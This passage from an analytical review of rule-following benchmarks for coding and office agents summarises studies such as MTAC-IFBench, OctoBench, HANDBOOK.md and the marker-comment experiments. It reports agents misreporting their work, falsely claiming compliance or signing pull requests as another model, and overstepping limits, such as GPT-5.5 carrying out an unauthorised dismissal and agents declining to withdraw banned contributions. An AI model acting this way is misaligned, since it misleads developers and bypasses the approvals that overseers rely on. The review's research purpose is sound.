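One explanation is that models fall back on habits learned from training data. Tang tested this with twelve tasks that had six rules each, and marked two rules per task in advance as contrary to what models usually do. Across 247 runs, models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the marked rules.

This supports the explanation, but 36 of the 47 breaches came from two web-design tasks in which the models kept writing styles directly into the page elements instead of using CSS Modules, which keep them in a separate file. One of those tasks also required a single output file, so its rules conflicted. Tang then tried eight more unusual rules on Claude Opus. The model always followed seven of them, including bans on Python's standard logging library and on f-strings, a very common way to insert values into text. It didn't always follow the eighth,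 a ban on `urllib`.

Habit therefore seems to matter for some rules, but unusual rules are not always hard to follow. Tang also relied on judgement to decide which rules were unusual. A better test would measure how often a model complies with each rule with and without the rule in its prompt. McMillan's marker experiment does this, but only for a single artificial rule. None of the benchmarks with many types of rule reports both rates.

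Another explanation is that some rules need counting or planning ahead. A model writes from left to right, so by the time it reaches a third branch it may be too late to reorganize the function. The results in *SWE-IF* fit this explanation. Contest problems tend to need more complicated logic than practical tasks, and all seven models followed logic rules less often on them. Kimi K2 fell from 71% to 50%, and o4-mini from 90% to 68%. Six of the seven followed style rules more often on contest problems, so the drop did not extend to all kinds of rule.

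If planning is the difficulty, reasoning before answering should help. In MultiCodeIF, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, scored eight percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on both algorithms and coding style. But it scored 14 points lower on code quality and 28 lower on scenarios, where the request is vaguer. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models' training also differs in other ways. A direct test would keep the problem fixed and tighten the limit, for example from four branches to two. *SWE-IF* has adjustable limits, but its category rates combine results from different limits.

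Vague wording causes a different kind of failure. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) examined code that two models wrote under rules stated in prose. Every genuine deviation involved a rule that did not specify which inputs it covered. Under one such rule, about invalid input, a model's repeated attempts split three to two over whether to treat 0 as invalid. Models also applied a rule about preserving data types to cases that belonged to another rule. Tang's `urllib` failures may be similar, since someone could read that ban as covering only network access.

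Vague rules are also hard to judge. When Mehralian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat judgments made by Claude Sonnet 4, the two agreed on 82% of them. Disagreement of that size could account for a fair part of the failures on cosmetic rules. Measuring how much would require testing a quality rule and a precise version of it on the same tasks, which none of these benchmarks did.

### Misunderstood, or understood and not applied?

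A model that breaks a rule may have misread it, or may have understood it and still written something else. The clearest evidence for the latter is the gain Mehralian and colleagues found with follow-up instructions. The table breaks down their Python results by type. The first rate is for instructions given with the problem, and the second is for follow-ups.

| Model | Structural | Semantic | Cosmetic |
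|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% → 96% | 77% → 96% | 55% → 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81% → 95% | 69% → 86% | 71% → 84% |
| GPT-4o | 65% → 82% | 37% → 80% | 51% → 87% |

GPT-4o followed 37% of semantic instructions when they were given at the start and 80% when they were given afterwards, as requests to change existing code. It probably understood most of the instructions it failed to follow at the start, since a model has to know what dynamic programming is to rewrite a program to use it. But the existing code may have made some instructions clearer, and it also helped the judge.

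Models show a similar gap in security, which may help explain why security is so hard for them in CIFE. *SoK* (2026), a review and analysis of secure code generation research, finds that models usually know the relevant security practices but often fail to apply them in working code. In most cases, though, the model knew the practice and applied it correctly. The paper also distinguishes following a practice from being secure, because code can follow the stated practice and still be open to attack. Extra security training did not close the gap in the model the paper examined most closely.

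Models can also fail to apply what they know by obeying an incorrect instruction. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave five models incorrect instructions for repairing faulty code. The models overwhelmingly judged the instructions wrong when asked to evaluate them, but made more errors under those instructions when asked to write the repair.

Models also sometimes misunderstand the rule itself. *Are They All Good?* (2025) examined the reasoning that models write before their code and found cases where it missed or misread an explicit requirement. In one task, the program had to turn the file name `foo.txt` into the search pattern `sh:**/*foo.txt*/**`, but the model's reasoning only added `/**` to the end of the name.

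None of these studies measures how much each of the two causes contributes. That would require asking a model whether finished programs satisfy a rule, then having it write code under the same rule, for every type of rule. Chambon and colleagues come closest, though only for complexity. The best score for identifying the time complexity of existing code was 41.4%, from a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, while the best score for writing code to a required complexity was 6.5%. Since even the best recognition score was low, a lack of understanding is probably a substantial part of the problem for these rules.

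## Do coding agents keep to the rules over a whole session?

Coding agents follow most of their rules at any given point in a session but seldom all of them, and they do worse as the session goes on. In the most detailed test so far, the best model followed 80% of its rules on average but followed every rule in only 13% of rounds.

Rules are harder to follow over a whole session than in a single request. The text the model works from keeps growing as the agent reads files and runs commands, and users add rules or change old ones. Many rules also concern how the agent works, such as which commands it may run, so it can break them at any step and still deliver good code.

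### Seven rounds of requests

MTAC-IFBench consists of 100 software projects, each built over five to ten rounds of requests. Wen and colleagues began with one-off requests for work such as web pages, data analysis and small applications. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro split each request into steps, starting with a bare skeleton and adding features in later rounds. A second model, Seed-2.0-Pro, then wrote up to eight rules into the project's rules file. In each round it could also add or replace up to two rules in the user's message. Seventeen students inspected the projects and removed any with unclear or contradictory instructions.

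A rule stays in force until a later message replaces it. Some examples are:

- Write all code comments in Chinese.
- Back up a file before modifying it.
- Put exactly four comment lines in every code file.
- Write the plan for each change to `task_plan.md` before making it.

The paper gives an average of 91 rules per project, but that figure counts each rule once for every round in which it applies. The rules are probably harder than those in most projects, because Seed-2.0-Pro was told to choose rules that an agent would be likely to break if nobody stated them.

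Eleven models worked through the projects in Claude Code. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Rule-level rate | From rounds 1–2 to 9–10 | All-rules rate | From rounds 1–2 to 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 80.4% | 85.8% → 76.1% | 12.7% | 27.6% → 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 82.4% → 76.2% | 8.7% | 19.0% → 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.7% | 79.6% → 67.7% | 6.4% | 14.5% → 0% |
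| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.2% | 80.7% → 62.5% | 7.8% | 18.6% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 81.6% → 58.2% | 11.1% | 28.1% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.7% | 72.4% → 49.7% | 1.9% | 4.5% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.6% | 68.3% → 50.5% | 1.1% | 4.0% → 0% |

From the seventh round on, eight of the eleven models never satisfied every rule. The checkers' errors make the rates of full compliance look somewhat worse than they are, but they can't explain a fall from 28% to zero.

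A short test would have predicted the later rounds poorly. In the first two rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest all-rules rate of any model, and its rule-level rate was within a point of Claude Opus 4.6's. By the last two rounds, its rule-level rate was 18 points below Opus's.

### Why later rounds go worse

Agents follow individual rules less often as the rounds go on. The rate at which they follow every rule falls too, but that would happen even if they followed each rule as well as before, because most rounds add rules.

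Some of that fall may come from earlier violations that the agent never fixed. The checkers examine the project as it stands after each round, so a file that broke a rule in round 2 can fail the same check in round 6. The mix of projects also changes, since only the longer ones reach a ninth round.

Agents' adherence to rules in the rules file declined much less over the rounds than their adherence to rules in the user's messages. A growing share of the rules comes from those messages, which lowers average adherence. The two groups contain different rules, so for 30 projects, Wen and colleagues also moved the contents of the rules file into either the system prompt or the first user message. Agents usually followed the same rules best when the file contained them.

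Agents had the most trouble with rules that replaced earlier ones. If a user asks for comments in Chinese in round 2 and in English in round 5, the agent has to apply the new rule while the old one is still in the conversation, and it may also have to translate the comments it has already written. Wen and colleagues think that the old rules interfere with the new ones. That is plausible, but their results don't separate interference from the extra work of converting existing code.

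The type of rule also makes a difference. Agents were almost perfect on file encoding and on where to put files, which they can settle once, when they create a file. They did worst on:

- coordinating steps, such as running independent commands in parallel
- general approaches to programming, such as not adding error handling for impossible situations
- naming conventions
- numerical limits

A naming convention gets harder to keep as a project grows, because a single wrong name breaks it. A rule that requires an exact number of comment lines is also hard to keep, because any later edit to the file can change the count.

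Other studies have found declines too. McMillan's marker comments became less common from one function to the next within a single session. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the eight models it tested were less likely to satisfy every rule in longer runs, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the exception. Its evidence is weaker than MTAC-IFBench's on this point, because the number of steps in a run depends partly on how hard the task is, and harder tasks could also lead to more broken rules.

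### Single checks and whole tasks

An agent can break a rule even after only a few rounds of requests. Most of OctoBench's 217 tasks have only one round, but each task has about 33 yes-or-no checks. The rules come from many places, including the system prompt, the user's request, the rules file, tool descriptions, notes saved from earlier sessions, and skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of job.

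To make the checks, Ding and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then listed the requirements that applied in those runs, and people reviewed the lists. Three judge models scored the tested agents on everything they did, including the commands they ran, so an agent could fail a check even if its final code was fine.

All eight models passed between 80% and 86% of the checks. They passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks:

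| Model | Checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

The best and worst models differed by only six points on single checks, but the best completed nearly three times as many tasks without a breach. The best model's breaches clustered even more than GPT-4o's did in CIFE. If they had been spread at random, fewer than 1% of tasks would have been free of them. Some models were particularly weak on skill files. MiniMax-M2.1, which came second overall, passed every skill-file check 12% of the time, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.5.

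A similar gap appears outside programming. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks, such as scheduling exit interviews or processing insurance paperwork. Each task comes with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, which works much like a very long rules file. The results show how well agents follow a long document of rules while using tools, though they don't directly measure coding style. Programs carry out all the checks, so no judge model can distort the scores.

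Each task has about 13 checks, and more than a quarter of them test for forbidden actions. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best result, passing every check in 36.2% of runs. The best model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 23.5%, and Grok 4.3 came last with 0.8%.

Many of the failed runs missed only one check. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed check per run, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9% to about 46%. This is not very reassuring, because the missed requirement was often an approval or a mandatory hold, which a company would care about more than most of the other checks.

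More reasoning helped only a little. The highest reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by three percentage points and Claude Fable 5's by two. It made no difference to GPT-5.5's score and lowered GLM 5.2's by almost three points.

### The effect of the harness

Changing the harness can affect adherence even when the model and the rules stay the same. Wen and colleagues reran eight of their models on the same projects in OpenCode. GLM-5.2's rule-level rate fell from 80.4% to 76.8%, and its all-rules rate from 12.7% to 6.7%. Six of the eight models had lower rule-level rates in OpenCode. The other two, Seed-2.0-Pro and Qwen3.5-27B, improved by about one percentage point or less.

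Wen and colleagues also report that adherence declined less over the rounds in OpenCode, which they attribute to how it manages the growing conversation. The decline was smaller for six of the models, most clearly for Qwen3.5-27B, which lost 7 points between the first and last rounds instead of 18. But it was larger for Qwen3.6-Plus and Seed-2.0-Pro. Five of the six models with smaller declines started at least three points lower in OpenCode, so their adherence had less room to fall.

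The differences between harnesses look much bigger in OctoBench. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 28% of tasks in Claude Code, 20% in Kilo and 40% in Droid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 17%, 4% and 8%. The overall averages fit these figures only if about four-fifths of the tasks ran in Claude Code and about 6% (thirteen or fourteen tasks) in Droid. So the tasks seem to have differed between harnesses, and a few easy ones could explain Opus's high score in Droid. MTAC-IFBench is the better guide here, and its results suggest that the choice of harness changes compliance with single rules by a few percentage points.

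### Rules that agents have to look for

In all these tests, someone gave the agent the rules or told it where to find them. Open-source projects often can't do that. Many now have rules about contributions written with AI, but the rules may be in a guide for human contributors or in a template for pull requests, the proposals outsiders use to submit changes.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents find a project's rules on AI contributions. They asked four agents to fix 106 reported bugs from 49 projects and prepare a pull request for each. For each bug, they scored the agent on one of the project's rules. Some rules require contributors to disclose the use of AI or run certain checks, while others ban AI contributions altogether or reserve a step for a human.

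The agents opened the file containing the rule in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting projects whose rule the harness loaded automatically. They still complied with some of the rules, apparently because they already tended to do what those rules required. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 ran the required checks without help in 92% of its runs, while GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 4%.

The researchers then copied the exact rule into AGENTS.md, which every harness in the study loaded at the start:

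| What the rule requires | Rule copied into AGENTS.md? | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | No | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose the use of AI | Yes | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Run certain checks | No | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Run certain checks | Yes | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Refuse to contribute | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
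| Refuse to contribute | Yes | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 25 to 30 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Copying the rule made disclosure much more common for three of the four agents. It had almost no effect on the required checks, although the paper's abstract lists quoting the rule among the measures that helped with both.

Telling an agent afterwards which rule it had broken worked far better for getting it to run the checks. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had almost never run them, did so in all 27 cases where it got such a message, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 16 of 19. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 each corrected 18 of 19 disclosure failures.

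Ding and colleagues also tried this kind of feedback on tasks with many more rules, telling four models which checks they had failed and letting them try again. The share of tasks on which the model passed every check rose by 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 17 for ChatGLM-4.6, but no model reached 50%. Feedback can evidently fix one known breach quite reliably, but it is much less likely to fix a long list of breaches without missing one or causing another.

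### Rules that tell the agent to stop

Agents did worst on rules that required them not to do the work. No agent left a human-only step to a human, and none refused to contribute to a project that banned AI contributions unless the researchers intervened. When the researchers copied the ban into AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never did, so the abstract's claim that agents never refuse under any condition is slightly exaggerated. When the researchers pointed out the ban after the work was done and asked the agents to withdraw it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

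Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it. They suspect this is because training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping.

The results on bans may have another explanation. The user had asked for a bug fix, and some harnesses tell the model that a direct request overrides the rules file, so an agent that follows that ranking will write the fix. Ding and colleagues saw the same preference in a separate set of 32 tasks with deliberate conflicts. When the user's request contradicted the project's documentation, models followed the user in 67% to 96% of cases. Arguably, a ban on AI contributions also applies mainly to the person who submits the pull request. But this doesn't explain why agents kept their work after the researchers directly asked them to withdraw it.

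It also doesn't explain an example from HANDBOOK.md, in which a handbook allowed only two named people to authorize an immediate dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email. In every run that Panavas and colleagues examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal, which included revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure. In one run it searched for written authorization from the two people, noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway.

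Claude Opus 4.8 failed in a different way on a finance task that required a manager to approve any item over $5,000. A junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. The model found the approval and looked up who had posted it. Although it had by then retrieved all the information it needed, it misidentified the analyst as the company's financial controller and cleared the item.

Panavas and colleagues interpret such cases as a sign that a document's influence fades as more steps and competing messages follow it. They inferred this from reading failed runs and did not vary how much followed the document. In the dismissal case, at least, the model had just checked the rule, so fading influence seems a less likely cause than a poor choice between two instructions.

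### How often developers object

Benchmarks tend to set more rules, and stranger ones, than ordinary users do. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.4 read the logs and picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

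Agents violated a constraint the developer had set in 38.3% of episodes, making this the most common kind. There were about 6,200 such episodes, or 30 for every 100 sessions. Some sessions contained several, so fewer than 30% of sessions had any. However, the logs don't show breaches that developers missed or fixed without comment.

Few of the paper's examples concern code style. Agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, marked tasks as done without the required approval, or turned a minimal database change into a full migration. The category also seems to include limits that nobody stated. In the paper's main example, an agent repeatedly made changes that risked deleting a store of user accounts, and according to the description, it should have inferred the constraint. The 38.3% therefore overstates the share of complaints about explicit rules.

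Broken constraints made up 49% of episodes in command-line tools, such as Claude Code, and 32% in code editors. Complaints about broken constraints were still more frequent in editors, at roughly four per 100 user messages compared with two or three in command-line tools, because editors had more episodes of all types per message (0.132 compared with 0.051). However, a command-line agent usually does more work between messages, so its users have fewer chances to object.

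Complaints per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share about broken constraints grew. We can't tell from these two trends whether complaints about broken constraints became more or less common. Agents improved faster in other respects, such as writing faulty code less often.

The study offers some evidence that forgetting is not the main cause. GPT-5.4 attributed 74% of the constraint violations to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. It attributed only 4% of all episodes to lost context. But the first label includes any case that fits no other cause, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about causes only 72% of the time.

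Agents rarely noticed these problems themselves. Only 9% of all episodes had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained, and in 3% it corrected itself without a complaint.

### Agents that report success anyway

Developers can't rely on an agent's closing summary to learn whether it followed the rules. In Tang and colleagues' data, the agent misreported the state of its own work in 23% of episodes. In more than a quarter of those, it had also broken a constraint, sometimes saying it had met a condition when it clearly had not.

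Panavas and colleagues found that in nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. One handbook allowed only laboratory results from the past six months, but Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request to an insurer with a result one day too old. The date was in the file's name, but the model never opened the file and then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

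The contribution rules led to false statements of another kind. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes disclosed the use of AI but signed the pull request as Claude, a competitor's model. Some agents ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI. A script that only looked for a disclosure would have passed the false signatures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harness should fill in the model's name, since it already has that information.

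### Models from autumn 2026

The newest models have results on a related but different question, which is whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October by the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses tasks that open-source developers built from their own projects. The results include:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
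| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

The developers wrote a list of criteria for each task and marked some as blocking, meaning that a maintainer would reject the code for failing them. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. These scores are therefore neither rule-level nor all-rules rates.

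*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's first version, whose method the new version largely keeps. Each prompt in the first version includes explicit guidelines on testing, linting and style, like those in a rules file. But many of the criteria concern things that a good contributor would infer, such as reusing code that the project already has and fixing a bug everywhere it occurs.

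One of the original tasks shows how hard it can be to separate the two. It asks the agent to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, and Opus had arguably obeyed the literal instruction. It still failed, because a blocking criterion required the whole message to go through the function so that a later change to the function would affect every line.

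Cognition says that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications and that unstated expectations are now the harder problem, but it gives no adherence rate to support the first claim. MTAC-IFBench lends that claim some support if "specification" means what the program should do. Claude Opus 4.6 delivered 90% of the functions that users requested but satisfied 79% of the rules about how to work and write the code. It delivered every function in 37% of projects and satisfied every rule in 9% of rounds. Not every model fits this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 71% of the rules and delivered 67% of the functions. All of these models are older than the ones in Cognition's table, which could be considerably better at following explicit rules over a long session.

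## Does it matter how a rule is worded and where it is placed?

The wording of a rule can matter a great deal. In one experiment, rewording a rule changed how often one model followed it by more than 50 percentage points, although other models reacted much less. Neither the position of a rule within the rules file nor the length of the file has had a detectable effect so far. Most of this evidence comes from two experiments that used rules about marker comments, which are easy to check but unlike most rules developers write.

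### One rule in four wordings

Tsuchida and colleagues added one line to the end of real projects' rules files, asking for their `# @tracked` marker. They wrote the line in four ways:

- **Direct order:** add the comment to "every Python function you add or modify".
- **Order with a reason:** the same sentence, plus "because our code-audit system uses this marker to identify agent-touched functions".
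- **Condition:** "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment".
- **Prohibition:** "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

All four wordings require the same thing. The team tested each wording on 86 tasks from ten repositories, three times per task, with four pairs of model and harness. The table shows the share of sessions in which every new or changed function carried the marker.

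| Model (harness) | Direct order | With a reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (qwen-code) | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (qwen-code) | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

No wording was best for every model. Giving a reason did not change Opus 5's rate, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points and tripled gpt-oss-120b's. The wording also changed the gap between models. Opus 5 led Sonnet 5 by 6 points with the direct order and by 53 points with the prohibition.

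The most consistent result is that the conditional wording did worse than both forms of the direct order in the three models whose results differed significantly between wordings. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily overlook a conditional rule because it first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition.

An older benchmark gives this explanation some support. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, tested models on 707 long instructions built from the system prompts of 50 real agents. GPT-4o satisfied 58% of the plainly stated rules but only 35% of the conditional ones, and all fifteen models did worse on conditional rules. The team then removed the conditions from rules that four of the models had broken. In somewhat more than 30% of cases, the model then complied, which suggests that it had misjudged whether the condition applied. In the remaining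 cases it still broke the rule, so the condition was not the main problem.

The explanation fits the marker experiment less well, because the direct order also applies only to functions that the agent adds or changes. The agent therefore has to notice the same thing under either wording. Both forms of the direct order also contain the word "every", while the condition and the prohibition refer to "a Python function". An agent that marks one function and then stops clearly breaks only the direct order, but it would fail the session under all four wordings. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence for each style and acknowledge that a gap may come from the particular sentence. Adding "every" to the conditional version would be an easy way to test whether that word contributes to the gap.

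The result for prohibitions is also narrow. Most prohibitions in rules files forbid an action, such as editing generated files, whereas the one tested here forbids leaving something out, which is a roundabout way of requiring it. Sonnet 5's 17% is a good reason to avoid that wording, but we can infer little from it about how well the model obeys a simple "do not".

### Is it the model or the harness?

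The open-weight models almost never complied, but the experiment can't show whether the models or their harness caused this. Both Claude models ran in Claude Code, and both open-weight models ran in qwen-code. Each harness inserts the rules file into the prompt in its own way, so the same line may reach the model in a different form. Running gpt-oss-120b in Claude Code as well would have helped to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

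The harness must have loaded the file at least some of the time, because changing the wording raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from under 1% to 20%. Comparisons within a harness are also sound, so we can say that Opus 5 followed this rule more often than Sonnet 5 did and was less affected by the wording.

### Moving the rule around

McMillan kept the wording of his `// @tracked` rule fixed and changed the file. In 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects, the agents wrote or changed 16,050 functions. The main comparisons all use Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one of those projects, with 50 sessions for each version of the file.

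| What he changed | Versions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Line containing the rule (250-line file) | 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of rules files | 1, 2, 4 | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradicting rule in another file | absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable, nor was any effect of the three combinations he tested, such as length together with position. But failing to detect an effect is not in itself evidence that there is none, and the four results differ in whether they provide such evidence.

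McMillan found positive evidence that neither file length nor the contradicting rule had an effect. By his Bayes factors, the data were about ten times as likely if length had no effect as if it had one, and about nineteen times as likely for the contradicting rule. These ratios depend on the effect size assumed in advance, but they stayed above four to one under every assumption he tried. The length test looked for a steady rise or fall, so it is weaker evidence against the possibility that medium-length files do best.

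The study did not detect an effect of the rule's position or the number of files. Its claim that the data rule out effects larger than about six points seems too strong. The largest differences were about six points (68% with the rule at the top of the file versus 62% at the bottom, and 68% with one file versus 62% with four), with a margin of error of roughly six points. The true effects could be anywhere from nothing to about twelve points. Putting an important rule near the top takes no extra effort and might help a little.

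The marker rule stayed in the main rules file in every version, so the experiment does not test whether a rule works better in a separate file for the folder it concerns. Claude Code loads such a file only when the agent works in that folder.

Position could matter more in longer lists of rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which models had to include a list of given words in a business report. When the list was short, a word's position hardly mattered. With 150 to 200 words, models missed later words noticeably more often than earlier ones, and with still more words the errors evened out again. In another study the paper reviews, GPT-4 favored words early in the list, while a small Llama model favored late ones. These are writing tasks, but they suggest that a single test with one model can't establish whether position matters.

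Whether rules work better in the system prompt or the user's message also seems to depend on the model. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models up to 160 rules for a short essay. With 160 rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 7 percentage points more of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 9 points fewer, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable difference.

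### Contradictions

The result for contradicting rules is surprising because Anthropic warns Claude Code users that the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. McMillan's second file included the rule "Do not add non-documentation comments inside function bodies." The marker is such a comment, yet agents added it just as often. The marker rule may have prevailed because it was more specific and came with a reason. The result could differ if the two rules were equally specific, or if the contradicting rule mentioned the marker by name.

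A rules file can also contradict the code when a team changes a convention and forgets to update the file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` versus logging. They had Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) add a feature to each project.

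The agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. The main exceptions were choices about how to store amounts of money and configuration settings, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

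Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal rules file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence instructed the agents to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation and to report each conflict. The agents followed the code in 91% of their choices, up from 4%, and stopped rewriting working code.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behavior to how the text reaches the model. The harness presents the rules file as instructions, and Claude Code adds that they "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The code arrives only as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not vary how the code reached the model. It does show that an extra instruction can have a very large effect if it settles which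 of two sources takes precedence, which McMillan's contradicting rule did not do.

### Fewer markers as a session goes on

Across all versions of the file in McMillan's main experiment, about 63% of functions included the marker. The rate varied much more between tasks than between versions: 84% for a reusable button, 71% for an analytics dashboard and 45% for a reorganized sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that mainly involved changing existing code, but one task is not enough to show that such work is harder in general.

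The model and the project mattered too. With the same file, Sonnet 4.6 marked 68% of functions on the main project and 57% on the larger one. Opus 4.6 marked 55% on the main project. Opus 4.7 reached 82%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code that let it reason before answering. It also responded to a quarter of its tasks with a question instead of code.

The one clear trend was within sessions. With each further function the agent wrote, the odds that it would add the marker fell by 5.6% on average. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 90% chance means odds of 9. If the effect were constant, the odds after ten more functions would be:

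9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.06

This is a probability of 5.06 / 6.06, or about 83.5%. The same change in odds causes a larger percentage-point drop for an agent that starts lower. An agent that began at 63% would fall to about 49%.

The effect is not constant, however, and McMillan is careful to point this out. The average combines three quite different tasks:

| Task | Average functions per session | Change in odds per function |
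|---|---|---|
| Login system | 16.0 | no detectable change |
| Sidebar | 17.5 | −4.5% |
| Dashboard | 15.0 | −16.9% |

At the dashboard's rate, a 90% chance would fall to about 59% after ten functions. In the login task, the rate fell early and then recovered, which a single average hides. (The two other tasks produced only one or two functions each, too few to show a trend.)

McMillan noticed the trend in his results but had not planned to test for it, so it needs to be tested again on new data. The trend is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is strong and also appeared with Opus 4.6 and on the larger project. It is harder to interpret, because functions written late in a session differ from those written early.

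The type of file made a large difference. In the dashboard task, agents marked 98% of the functions in component files (reusable parts of the interface) that were among the first three functions of the session. The share fell to 66% for the fourth to fifteenth functions and 14% for the sixteenth to twenty-third. In page and layout files, the share stayed high throughout. A change in the mix of files therefore doesn't fully explain the decline, since it also occurred within component files, but the agents hadn't simply lost track of the rule either, since they kept following it in page and layout files.

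The timing of the first mistake is also evidence against simple forgetting. In sessions with at least one missing marker, the agent typically first omitted it at the fourth function, but agents still marked 55% of the functions after the first omission. Even in sessions where the agent mentioned the rule, 28% of functions lacked the marker. Each session had only one user request, so the trend is separate from the decline over successive requests in MTAC-IFBench.

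### Counting functions or sessions

Opus 5's 78% is the share of sessions that complied fully, while Sonnet 4.6's 63% is a share of functions, so the two can't be compared directly. If McMillan's main experiment had required full compliance, only 394 of its 1,150 sessions (34%) would have passed. Nearly all of those were on the two tasks with one or two functions. His figures for each task imply that agents marked every function in at most 16 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks, or about 2%.

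The 2% and 78% figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that newer models have improved by that much. The comparison depends heavily on how many functions the agents changed per session, which Tsuchida and colleagues do not report. If omissions are random, a 78% rate per session corresponds to 88% per function when a session has two functions, and to 98% when it has ten. The programming languages, tasks and wordings also differ.

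Counting whole sessions can also make the effect of wording look larger. If each of Sonnet 5's sessions had five functions, its rates of 72% for the direct order and 36% for the condition would correspond to about 94% and 81% of functions. The wording would then have changed the agent's behavior on only about one function in eight, though the larger gap would still matter to a developer who needs a marker on every function.

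Compliance may also vary more across ordinary rules than it did with the marker. In 6,541 real commits by agents, Voria and colleagues found a sharp split between instructions that agents followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. Rewording is unlikely to do much for a rule that an agent already follows every time. The marker results are mixed on whether it can help with a rule that the agent almost always breaks. A better wording raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from under 1% to 20%, but no wording got Qwen3-Coder-Next above 1.3%.

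### Should rules files be short?

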